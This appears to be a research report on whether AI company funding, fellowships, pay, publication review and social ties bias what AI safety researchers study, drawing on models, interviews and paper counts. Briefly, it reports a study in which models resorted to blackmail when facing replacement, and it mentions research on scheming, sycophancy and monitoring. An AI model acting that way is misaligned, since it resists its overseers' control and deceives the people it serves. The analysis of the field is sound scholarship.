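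In the model described in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023), twenty scientists choose between two options, such as two treatments. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%, but the scientists don't know this. Each scientist tries the treatment that currently looks better to them, then updates their opinion based on their own results and those of their contacts.

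Holman and Bruner added three features to this standard setup:

- **Different methods:** The same treatment looks more successful in some scientists' experiments than in others'. The model draws each scientist's success rate at random from a bell curve around the true rate, and a wider curve represents a community with more varied methods.
- **Different productivity:** A company funds scientists whose methods are likely enough to give the results it wants, and the money lets them do more research.
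- **Turnover:** Some scientists leave the community and others join.

Even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect was larger when methods were more varied, because the company was more likely to find scientists whose methods suited it. Merit-based public funding made things worse. The company's money had already made its favoured scientists more productive, so the public funder tended to choose them too.

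Suppose ten scientists use a method that makes a product look better than it is, ten use a method that doesn't, and each runs one experiment a year. Half of the evidence then comes from the first method. If a company funds five experiments a year for each of the first ten scientists, their method accounts for 50 of the 60 experiments, or 83%, even though nobody has changed their method or misreported a result.

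Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that the original model unrealistically assumes the company knows in advance how likely each scientist is to produce a given result. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company had to learn this by funding people and seeing what they found. The company could still prevent agreement on the truth, and when methods varied enough, it could lead the community to the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect.

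Both models assume that a question has one right answer and that a company benefits if people believe a wrong one. But AI safety researchers are often choosing which problems to study, and a company that wrongly believes it can control a dangerous AI system may suffer from the mistake too. The models show how funding could bias the field, but not whether it has or by how much.

The process has occurred outside simulations. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* describes Harvard nutrition researchers who said industry money had made no difference to their work. They may have been right, because the funding went to people who already believed that fat caused heart disease. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) emphasises that the chosen scientists need not be doing bad research.

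An initial advantage can also grow. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which funding helps scientists publish, and publications help them win prestigious positions, from which their views spread. In the later study of social media research, 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. This concentration fits the loop, but it would also occur if companies sought out scientists who were already prominent.

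### Selection and conversion

Holman and Bruner's model illustrates a *selection effect*, in which a field tilts towards certain methods because people who already favour them get the jobs, funding or promotions. A field can also tilt because people change their views after joining or working with a company, which is a *conversion effect*. Hiring someone who has always thought interpretability was the most promising approach is an example of selection. If someone joins believing that companies should stop building more capable models, and two years later believes that good monitoring is enough, that may be conversion, though they may also have learned something that justified the change.

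Researchers accused of capture often feel that the accusation questions their honesty. A researcher who can truthfully say "I believed this before I joined" has a good answer to the charge that the job changed their views. But that answer doesn't count against selection, which works through people who already held the view.

Selection can still change minds later on. In both models, the scientists keep their methods but update their opinions about the treatments, using evidence that the company's money has skewed. The same could happen to a student who has never dealt with an AI company. If most of the impressive papers are about interpretability, the student can reasonably conclude that interpretability is where progress is possible.

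Zingales writes that whether bias comes from selection or distortion "does not matter a great deal", because business gets a sympathetic faculty either way. The difference matters more here, because selection alone could bias a field without any cognitive capture. The remedies also differ. Funding people with other approaches would counteract selection, but it would do little for researchers whose views change once they work closely with a company.

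Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires intent. The company in Holman and Bruner's model meets that requirement because it deliberately picks scientists whose results will help it. But a real AI company might produce the same pattern without trying to influence the field, if it hired interpretability researchers only because it has models to inspect.

### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

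In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for signs of capture in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people in government, universities, think tanks and other organisations. None of the people they approached worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time.

The baseline problem appeared when Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve. Interviewees named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

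Experts identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and academic capture in 10. On academic capture, they said that companies fund research centres and that university researchers depend on companies for computing power, which can favour research useful to those companies. One former congressional staffer described something very close to selection, in which companies can back people who already sincerely share their beliefs rather than paying people to change their minds.

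Status, one of Kwak's three channels of influence, came up in seven interviews. One expert said that some elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described industry figures arguing that people who build AI understand it too well to be afraid of it. The status of AI builders resembles the prestige that financial models had before the 2008 crisis.

Other findings fit the comparison with finance less well. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak says they did with banks. That may be because there were hardly any AI regulators. At the time, no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

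The counts show which channels experts considered important, but not how much influence each channel had. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews were also about policy, so even the ten in which academic capture came up provide little evidence about which safety problems researchers choose to study.

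Critics had already raised worries about company money in AI research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) recounts that in 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' role in research to the tobacco industry's earlier role, and Whittaker compared it to the US military's. A story Wei and colleagues heard suggests that such ties are hard to avoid. At an AI ethics conference, a researcher asked a small circle of people critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

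In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit worried that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust. Another participant thought the AI safety community was probably prejudiced against universities because it believed much of the good research had come from elsewhere. Universities may therefore have less authority as an independent check in AI safety than in other fields.

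### Influence in both directions

Several frontier AI companies had founders or early staff who were already worried about AI. This is a major difference from the history of bank regulation, because banks did not grow out of a movement of people worried about financial crises.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI says it is concerned about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper that set out practical research problems for the field.

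Safety researchers also influenced the products. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, showed how to train a system on human preferences when the goal is hard to write down. Companies later used this approach to make chatbots more helpful. It is now one of the clearest examples of a lab-compatible method, but people concerned about safety helped develop it before there was a chatbot industry that could have influenced their work.

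Company staff and outside researchers may agree because both got their outlook from the same earlier community, rather than because the outsiders absorbed it from the companies. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the industry changed outsiders' minds than it was in finance, where regulators came to share beliefs that already suited the banks.

A shared origin doesn't rule out capture. People can found a company because they are worried about AI and then change their views under commercial pressure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that competition could push companies into a race to the bottom, whether or not anyone intends it.

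Selection could also have happened within the safety community. Some people who feared advanced AI thought careful developers should build it, and they could found or join a company. Most of those who thought nobody should build it had no reason to. The companies then became very valuable, and the people who had joined them gained money, computing power and jobs to offer the next generation of researchers.

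## How could company ways of thinking reach AI safety researchers?

Frontier companies can offer newcomers to AI safety a well-known supervisor, a high salary and powerful computers. Any of these could lead newcomers to adopt the company's way of thinking. Researchers who never join a company could also pick it up through the grants and friendships that connect them to company staff.

### Training

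Few universities teach AI safety as a subject, so many people enter the field through fellowships in which an established researcher supervises a short project. The largest programme, MATS, is a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 people have taken part since late 2021. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers.

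Beginners often don't know which problems matter. Their mentor usually proposes the project, comments on it every week and may later write them a reference, so they could easily pick up the mentor's priorities. In the MATS projects that Anthropic staff run, mentors pitch ideas, fellows get about a week to try some out, and whoever pitched a project supervises it. A mentor at Google DeepMind warns fellows not to expect to work on their own ideas. But Redwood Research also assigns projects by default, and someone with twelve weeks and little experience may learn more from a problem that an expert has thought through.

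Company staff supply many of the mentors at MATS. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from around the start of 2026, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd broke the programme down by topic, not by employer. About 27% of it was on evaluations, 26% on interpretability, and 18% on oversight and control, which means supervising models that may be untrustworthy. These three areas, which are usually compatible with the labs' work, made up roughly 71% of the total. Governance made up about 10%, a share that had barely changed in two years.

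Kidd said the main influence on this mix is a committee of 20 to 40 leading researchers, strategists and heads of organisations, which MATS surveys about each prospective mentor. The committee has tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, even though many of its members are governance researchers. Kidd thinks good governance research is harder to do, and points out that other fellowships specialise in it. MATS also picks some mentors for variety, because it suspects the committee of bias. A committee like this could pass the field's existing preferences on to each new cohort without any company asking it to, but it could also be good at spotting strong mentors.

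Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. Fellows choose from projects that fit the company's research priorities. The areas it lists include interpretability, control, security and the welfare of AI systems, but not limits on development. Some of the fellows' results still reflect badly on the industry. One group put 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement.

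Over 35% of past fellows in Anthropic's training programme later joined the company full-time. This shows that the programme is an important recruiting route, but not that it changed fellows' views, because applicants probably already think well of Anthropic's approach.

Where MATS graduates work is less clear. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In 2025 it counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the think tank RAND, but it didn't separate companies from the rest. The label "safety or security" also gives little information about which problems people study. In a 2024 MATS survey, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, or making models more powerful, and two of them were training new models at Anthropic.

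MATS graduates have gone on to work both inside and outside AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored Nina Panickssery, who then joined the company, and Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran Apollo Research, a separate organisation that tests models for deception. Another graduate, Naci Cankaya, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on ways to verify international agreements to restrain AI. MATS chose these examples to advertise the programme, so they don't show which paths are typical.

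### Careers and pay

The average stipend for a computer science PhD student is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The gap is smaller for researchers who have finished their training. Comparing fellowships is fairer because they recruit people at a similar stage. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for its mid-2026 fellowship cohorts, or about $16,700 a month. MATS pays $6,400 a month, though it also covers housing, meals and travel.

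Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers care about computing power, influence over what companies build and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach, as well as money. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that some recruits are coming for the money and not the mission. If he is right, some newer staff may be less committed to safety than the company's founders.

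Company teams have also been growing faster. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while the non-profit FAR.AI was doubling. If two teams start with 20 people each and grow at those rates for two years, one will have 180 and the other 80. Even if nobody changed their mind, a larger share of the field would then be using the larger team's preferred methods.

Hiring habits favour established methods too. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees placed the most weight on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a strong endorsement from a researcher they trusted. For technical jobs, they mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that almost nobody hires people whose strength is inventing new agendas, because they tend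 to start their own organisations.

A newcomer who wants a job is therefore wise to choose a topic that a well-known researcher already works on. This incentive would preserve an agenda whether it came from a company, a non-profit or a university. The incentive may not last, because most of the technical organisations in the MATS interviews expected people with new ideas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

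The hope of a company job may also affect what people say. In the forum post *Shortform*, Akash argues that many people entering AI safety want to work at a frontier company one day and believe that a reputation for criticising the companies would end their chances. Akash gives no figures, but if the belief is common, many of these people are in a similar position to Zingales's colleague, who could expect to lose access to payday lenders' data if she embarrassed the lenders. Such self-censorship starts as material capture, but newcomers who rarely hear criticism may conclude that there is little to criticise.

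Not everyone who joins a company adopts its interests. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Such tools could one day restrict their employers' main business. The signers asked only for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and the total doesn't separate safety researchers from other employees.

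In a comment under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic calls the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". They think a global moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course, although a controlled slowdown would probably be better still. They also believe their own work is probably good on balance, because they see value in Anthropic in particular doing well. Joining a company may therefore change what someone thinks they should personally do about the danger without changing how serious they think it is. It may also affect how openly they speak, since the commenter says company staff tend to be less blunt on these subjects than they should be.

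Some people turn the companies down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving university posts, including at their own institutions, Stanford and the University of Texas. Chandar and Frazier fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. They also acknowledge what they gave up, reporting that the median OpenAI researcher gets 3.1 days' worth of work from AI agents for each day of human labour and that company staff use models months ahead of any available to the public.

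Two people can't show how common such refusals are, but refusals by those most worried about company power would strengthen any selection effect.

### Access to models, computers and permission to publish

Some safety research is only possible inside a company. Suppose a team finds a way to make a model refuse harmful requests more often. Before using the method in a product, the company has to make sure it doesn't make the model worse at coding or following ordinary instructions. MATS's interviewees said nobody can study this work from outside, and that companies often fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

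Outsiders can do more in other areas. Kidd said plenty of excellent interpretability research uses models that anyone can download, since today's second-tier models are about as capable as the best of a few years ago. He was less sure about research on overseeing models stronger than their supervisors, where new problems may appear only in the most capable systems. Anthropic's own fellows mainly use downloadable models and public services, with a computing budget of around $15,000 a month. MATS offers its technical fellows up to $16,000.

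The belief that access to advanced models matters can influence researchers even when their work doesn't require it. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models, and that work without access can feel less relevant. Yet some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

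Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that as AI research moves to companies with privileged data and computing power, academics will find it harder to question or reproduce results about the companies' systems. For example, an outsider who doubts a published claim about an unreleased model can't rerun the experiment.

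If few people work on the subjects that companies have least reason to welcome, such as a cap on computing power or a treaty to pause development, lack of model access is unlikely to be the main reason. Designing such policies doesn't require looking inside an unreleased model.

Companies also control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than scientific quality. The employee said the review process affected which projects people were willing to begin, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may block.

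Abandoned ideas leave no record, so the effect on the research agenda could be much larger than the number of blocked papers suggests. However, the account comes from one anonymous person at one company, and practice may have varied over time. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer there had still been room for research with no commercial use, but he doubted that staying insulated would be as easy now.

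### Money

Companies pay some researchers directly. At its 2026 rates, Anthropic pays each fellow a stipend of about $67,000 over four months and provides about $60,000 more for computing. Even fellows who never take a job there spend those months on a problem the company considers important.

Most independent organisations depend on philanthropy instead, partly because American federal agencies have funded little alignment research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. MATS thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for their support, and at least three of the mentors MATS lists work at Coefficient Giving.

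Some of the donors have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, took part. Other ties are personal. Transformer notes that Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center after working at OpenAI, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

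A donor with shares in a company could lose money if research led to strict limits on the company. Grantmakers might avoid such research without being told to, and applicants might guess that proposals for it would fail. But these ties are not evidence of which applications the funders rejected, or why. Owning shares also does not determine a person's opinions. Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Some donors probably invested in Anthropic because they already thought a safety-minded company should exist, and would have funded similar research even if they had not invested.

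AI safety philanthropy may soon be tied more closely to company wealth. The blogger Zvi (2026) noted Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November in *AI #195*. The listing should make it easier for staff who own shares to sell them and give the money away, and some will presumably give to AI safety.

### Status and social ties

The bank regulators Kwak describes met industry lawyers at work and sometimes at the school gate. Many AI safety researchers have much closer contact with the industry. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find one in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners at a frontier company or in their own office. MATS provides its fellows with lunch, dinner and housing in Berkeley.

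These ties help people get work. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the roughly 100 respondents credited the programme with research skill, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Hiring acquaintances is a sensible way to save time, but it makes it harder for people with unfamiliar views to be hired.

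It is harder to establish whether status also directs research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability misguided and blames it on the "sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a similar point more lightly about academics who had taken up the subject, citing free pizza along with students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

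Anthropic has prominent interpretability researchers, so Hendrycks could be right. But a student can also do interpretability research cheaply on a downloaded model and have results within weeks, which would make it popular even if no company cared about it. The companies also don't all agree on its value. In late 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

### Effective altruism as a rival influence

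Much of the field's shared outlook is older than the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many of today's leading researchers say his writing about the dangers of superhuman AI drew them in. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited money and time, later made AI one of its main causes. Transformer says the movement dominates AI safety, partly because it took the problem seriously early.

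*Studying People to Study AI* cites Ahmed and colleagues (2023) among the scholars who have criticised these ties for encouraging people to think alike and excluding outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where the group forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

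They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and decides to work on its risks. The student then takes a job at a technology company building language models, and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evening. By this point the community has shaped most of the student's important career decisions.

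In this account, researchers hold the outlook before they take a job at a company, as some of the companies' founders did. Ahmed and colleagues don't measure how much of the outlook comes from the community and how much from employers. They also largely leave out neighbouring groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so we can't tell from their work whether AI safety is more uniform than other small, young fields.

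The forums have their own sources of status. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for specialists, people have to earn existing members' trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The forums also carry blunt attacks on the companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers "always 'No'" to whether engineers should work at a frontier company, arguing that the companies' main output brings dangerous systems closer.

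Company interests and effective altruism would both favour research on how to control a very capable model. They give people little reason to study how chatbot companies profit from their users' time, because that topic is awkward for business and has little to do with human extinction, the movement's greatest concern. Limits on AI development conflict with the companies' interests but fit that concern. If the field neglects ordinary consumer harms, effective altruism may therefore be as much to blame as the companies, but it is a weaker explanation for neglect of limits on development.

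Academic training can also narrow a field. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that those with technical backgrounds tended to place less value on research with human participants and collaborated less with other disciplines. About 71% of the sample worked in universities, so a preference for technical methods is not confined to company staff.

### What the field lost by growing up outside universities

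Transformer argues that AI safety built its own system for training, funding and publishing, which avoided many of the frustrations of academic life but removed a source of outside criticism. Krueger said that until quite recently most academics thought the field was "very fringe". Safety researchers often thought journals and conferences were too slow. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which feels like three years at the frontier.

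Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first answer is the most worrying, because people who only want to talk to their colleagues will rarely hear that the whole group has made a mistake.

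Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. A 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, compares the field to research on ape language in the 1970s, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into their animals' behaviour. It argues that a close-knit group that expects to find rogue behaviour may over-interpret ambiguous results. This would be groupthink, but it would make AI look more dangerous, and one would not expect that mistake from people who had absorbed the outlook of companies selling AI.

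Academic review might not have caught such errors. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had ChatGPT write their reviews that a major conference has condemned the practice. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers online before peer review, and safety researchers often get fast, detailed comments on their forums. Rajan's experience at Jackson Hole also shows that a distinguished academic can criticise a consensus without changing it.

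The lack of outside review probably matters most inside the companies, where commercial pressure adds to its effect. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. An independent reviewer could have asked for the same standard of evidence for both.

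## What does AI safety research study, and what does it leave out?

AI companies publish a lot of safety research on how to train and test models before release, and much less on what happens once people are using them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found this in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by comparing papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). But the university researchers also published little about harms that occur when models are in use, which makes the finding harder to interpret.

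### Choosing and sorting the papers

Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched OpenAlex, a public research database, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers, so they also collected research, including blog posts, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

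To find the safety research, they kept papers that used at least one of 23 terms, such as "alignment", "risk", "testing" or "privacy", and had a language model check whether each one was about safety. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. A language model then used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of eight categories: alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, privacy and security, ethics and bias, AI agents, policy and governance, or risks after deployment.

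Many papers have authors at several institutions, so each institution received credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's ten authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for a fifth of the paper and a fifth of its citations.

The categories skew the results toward pre-deployment research. The alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name, and a paper could belong to only one category. Several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were placed under alignment, although sycophancy affects customers every day. To compensate, Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords linked to particular harms and settings.

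### Who gets cited

The companies wrote about 30% of the generative AI papers from these eleven institutions but received 60% of the citations. Their papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. After accounting for topic, company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

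Citations measure attention, not quality or agreement. Researchers may cite a paper because they use its method, because it introduced a famous product, or because they think it is wrong. The data are also incomplete. They omit one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. The omission understates the companies' lead, but the size of its effect also shows that the totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. Still, a newcomer who starts with the most-cited work will mostly read papers written by companies.

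### Before and after release

Safety research made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and both subjects grew quickly over the period. Policy and the risks of deployed products remained low priorities. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities.

University researchers also did most of their testing on models in the laboratory. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models examine the testing papers and found that only around 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in real use. The share was similar for companies and universities.

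The keyword search covered medicine, finance, misinformation and several other areas where mistakes or manipulation could do serious harm. These areas made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table shows each area's share of each sector's generative AI papers, calculated from the study's counts. The last column shows whether each kind of research is lab-compatible.

| Research area | Share of company papers | Share of university papers | Lab-compatible? |
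|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, including training on human preferences | Large, no percentage given | No percentage given | Usually |
| Testing and evaluation | Large, no percentage given | No percentage given | Usually |
| Interpretability | No percentage given | No percentage given | Usually |
| False statements and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% | Usually: customers want accurate products |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% | Depends on the remedy |
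| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% | Depends on the remedy |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 0.5% | 1.5% | Depends on the remedy |
| Auditing, standards and disclosure | 0.5% | 0.4% | Depends on whether the rules are binding |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% | Often not: the remedy may reduce use |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 0.3% | 0.4% | Often not: the remedy may cost revenue |
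| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% | Usually not: the remedy may restrict training data |
| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | No data | No data | Usually not |
| Limits on development | No data | No data | Usually not |
| Whether to build a system at all | No data | No data | Usually not |

About a third of the company papers in these areas are about false statements or coding errors, which are also the problems companies have the clearest commercial reason to fix. Without these two topics, the figures are about 3% for companies and 5.4% for universities, a wider gap than before.

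However, companies don't lag furthest behind universities on the subjects that most threaten their business. They published proportionally less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but about the same on persuasion and sycophancy. The comparison rests on only 6 company papers and 16 university papers, so one research team could change it. Some of the company papers were also unflattering to the industry. Anthropic researchers found a flaw in the method that companies use to make their chatbots helpful. The people who rate models' answers, and the systems trained on those ratings, sometimes rank a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

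Many of the papers in the table aren't safety research. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety work. A paper on using a language model to summarise hospital records could count towards the medical total without discussing safety. The keywords also miss some relevant research. The search for behavioural harms included "addictive" and "persuasive", but a study of lonely people who become attached to a chatbot might use neither word.

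In 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams mapped safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including only technical work on models before release. Strauss and colleagues reused some of their data but broadened the definition to include harms that occur once models are in use. This could have uncovered company research that the earlier map left out, but they found little, and the emphasis they describe broadly matches the earlier findings.

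Published output did fall at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back results for competitive reasons. Companies may therefore be studying deployed products more than their papers show. They have the records of what users ask and how models respond, and they have good reasons to keep any embarrassing findings private.

### How many people work on each problem

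The number of papers on a problem is a poor guide to how many people work on it, especially inside companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field into research agendas and estimates the staff for most of them. The largest group, of more than 500 people, trains models to behave better by adjusting them in response to their own output. Most of these people work on the company teams that turn a raw model into a usable product.

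Yet the review lists only 18 publications under its two main headings for this work. It lists 62, including some repeats, for six agendas on how groups of AI systems and people interact, though perhaps 40 to 65 people work on those agendas. Counting papers would therefore make the smaller effort look more than three times as large as the bigger one.

Paper counts also miss some company research. According to Arb Research, OpenAI now puts much of its published safety work in its system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their data.

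Most of the other large agendas are also lab-compatible:

- **Reverse-engineering models' internal calculations:** 100 to 200 people.
- **Testing what models can do:** more than 100.
- **Attacking models to find their weaknesses:** more than 100.
- **Filters and monitors that block harmful output:** more than 100.

Some of the smallest agendas are more speculative. Between one and ten people work on mathematical theories of how powerful AI systems would behave, including whether they would let people correct them or shut them down. A similar number work on "Scientist AI", a proposal to build systems that make predictions but do not act on their own. Between 10 and 100 people work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, though that range is too wide to be very informative.

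New subjects can still grow quickly. In 2025, researchers discovered that training a model on one narrow bad behavior can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, a problem called emergent misalignment. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people were working on it by the end of that year.

Companies pay for much of the work on the larger agendas, but other funders also contribute. The review describes the funders of one popular interpretability method as "everyone, roughly". Google DeepMind also helps fund some of the small agendas on interactions between AI systems. So the agendas don't divide neatly into large ones funded by companies and small ones funded by others.

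These estimates are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects. The review, which Coefficient Giving funded, also leaves out policy, misuse and most work on restraining AI capabilities, so we can't use it to estimate how many people study limits on development.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives very different figures for the companies' size. It estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2025, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four companies would then employ only 15% of the field. Readers questioned the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

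Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, while Arb Research also includes the 500 people who train products to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Adding them would raise the companies' share from 15% to roughly half. Either way, safety is a small part of what companies do, with safety teams making up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies Arb Research compared.

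The growth analysis also covers about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Most people working on limits to AI development would be in this group, but the analysis doesn't count them separately. It lists 20 people at Pause AI and 5 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which want to halt development of the most advanced AI. It classes both as advocacy organisations, so these 25 people may do little research. The institute also had about ten people studying the mathematical foundations of goal-directed systems until that work ended in 2024. The other organisations listed under that topic have only eight people in total.

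### Deskilling and addiction

People can lose skills when they rely on AI to do their thinking, and some become dependent on chatbots for company. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) looked for research on these problems in the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025. More than 2,000 of the papers were about AI safety, but only 10 were about threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two papers dealt with addiction and none with deskilling.

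Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents released with seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, between 2022 and 2025. The companies regularly discussed hate speech, illegal content and factual errors, and had recently given more attention to cyberattacks and weapons. They said far less about addiction or the loss of skills.

The conference figures miss most work by psychologists, doctors and education researchers, who usually publish elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that these harms have received considerable attention in academia and the media, but find that the technical researchers who design and test AI systems have mostly ignored them. The neglect extends beyond conferences where companies have a strong presence. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes criticism of AI, false and misleading information was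 again the dominant safety topic.

That result seems to contradict Strauss and colleagues, who list misinformation and false statements among the neglected areas. They also report that companies have lost interest in bias, whereas Chalkidis and Søgaard found that discrimination and hate speech had always been a main concern in company documents. Both accounts could be right, since a company might test every model for bias and report the results in its documentation without publishing new research. The two teams also used different keywords, and a broad term like "factuality" will find many more papers than "hallucination" or "factual error". A claim that researchers neglect a subject is therefore much stronger when the count is close to zero, as it is for deskilling, than when the count depends on the choice of keywords.

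### The split between safety and ethics

Some of the research that seems to be missing from AI safety is done in the field of AI ethics. Researchers there study harms such as biased hiring software, and often ask who benefits from a system as well as whether it works. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined how often safety and ethics researchers work together.

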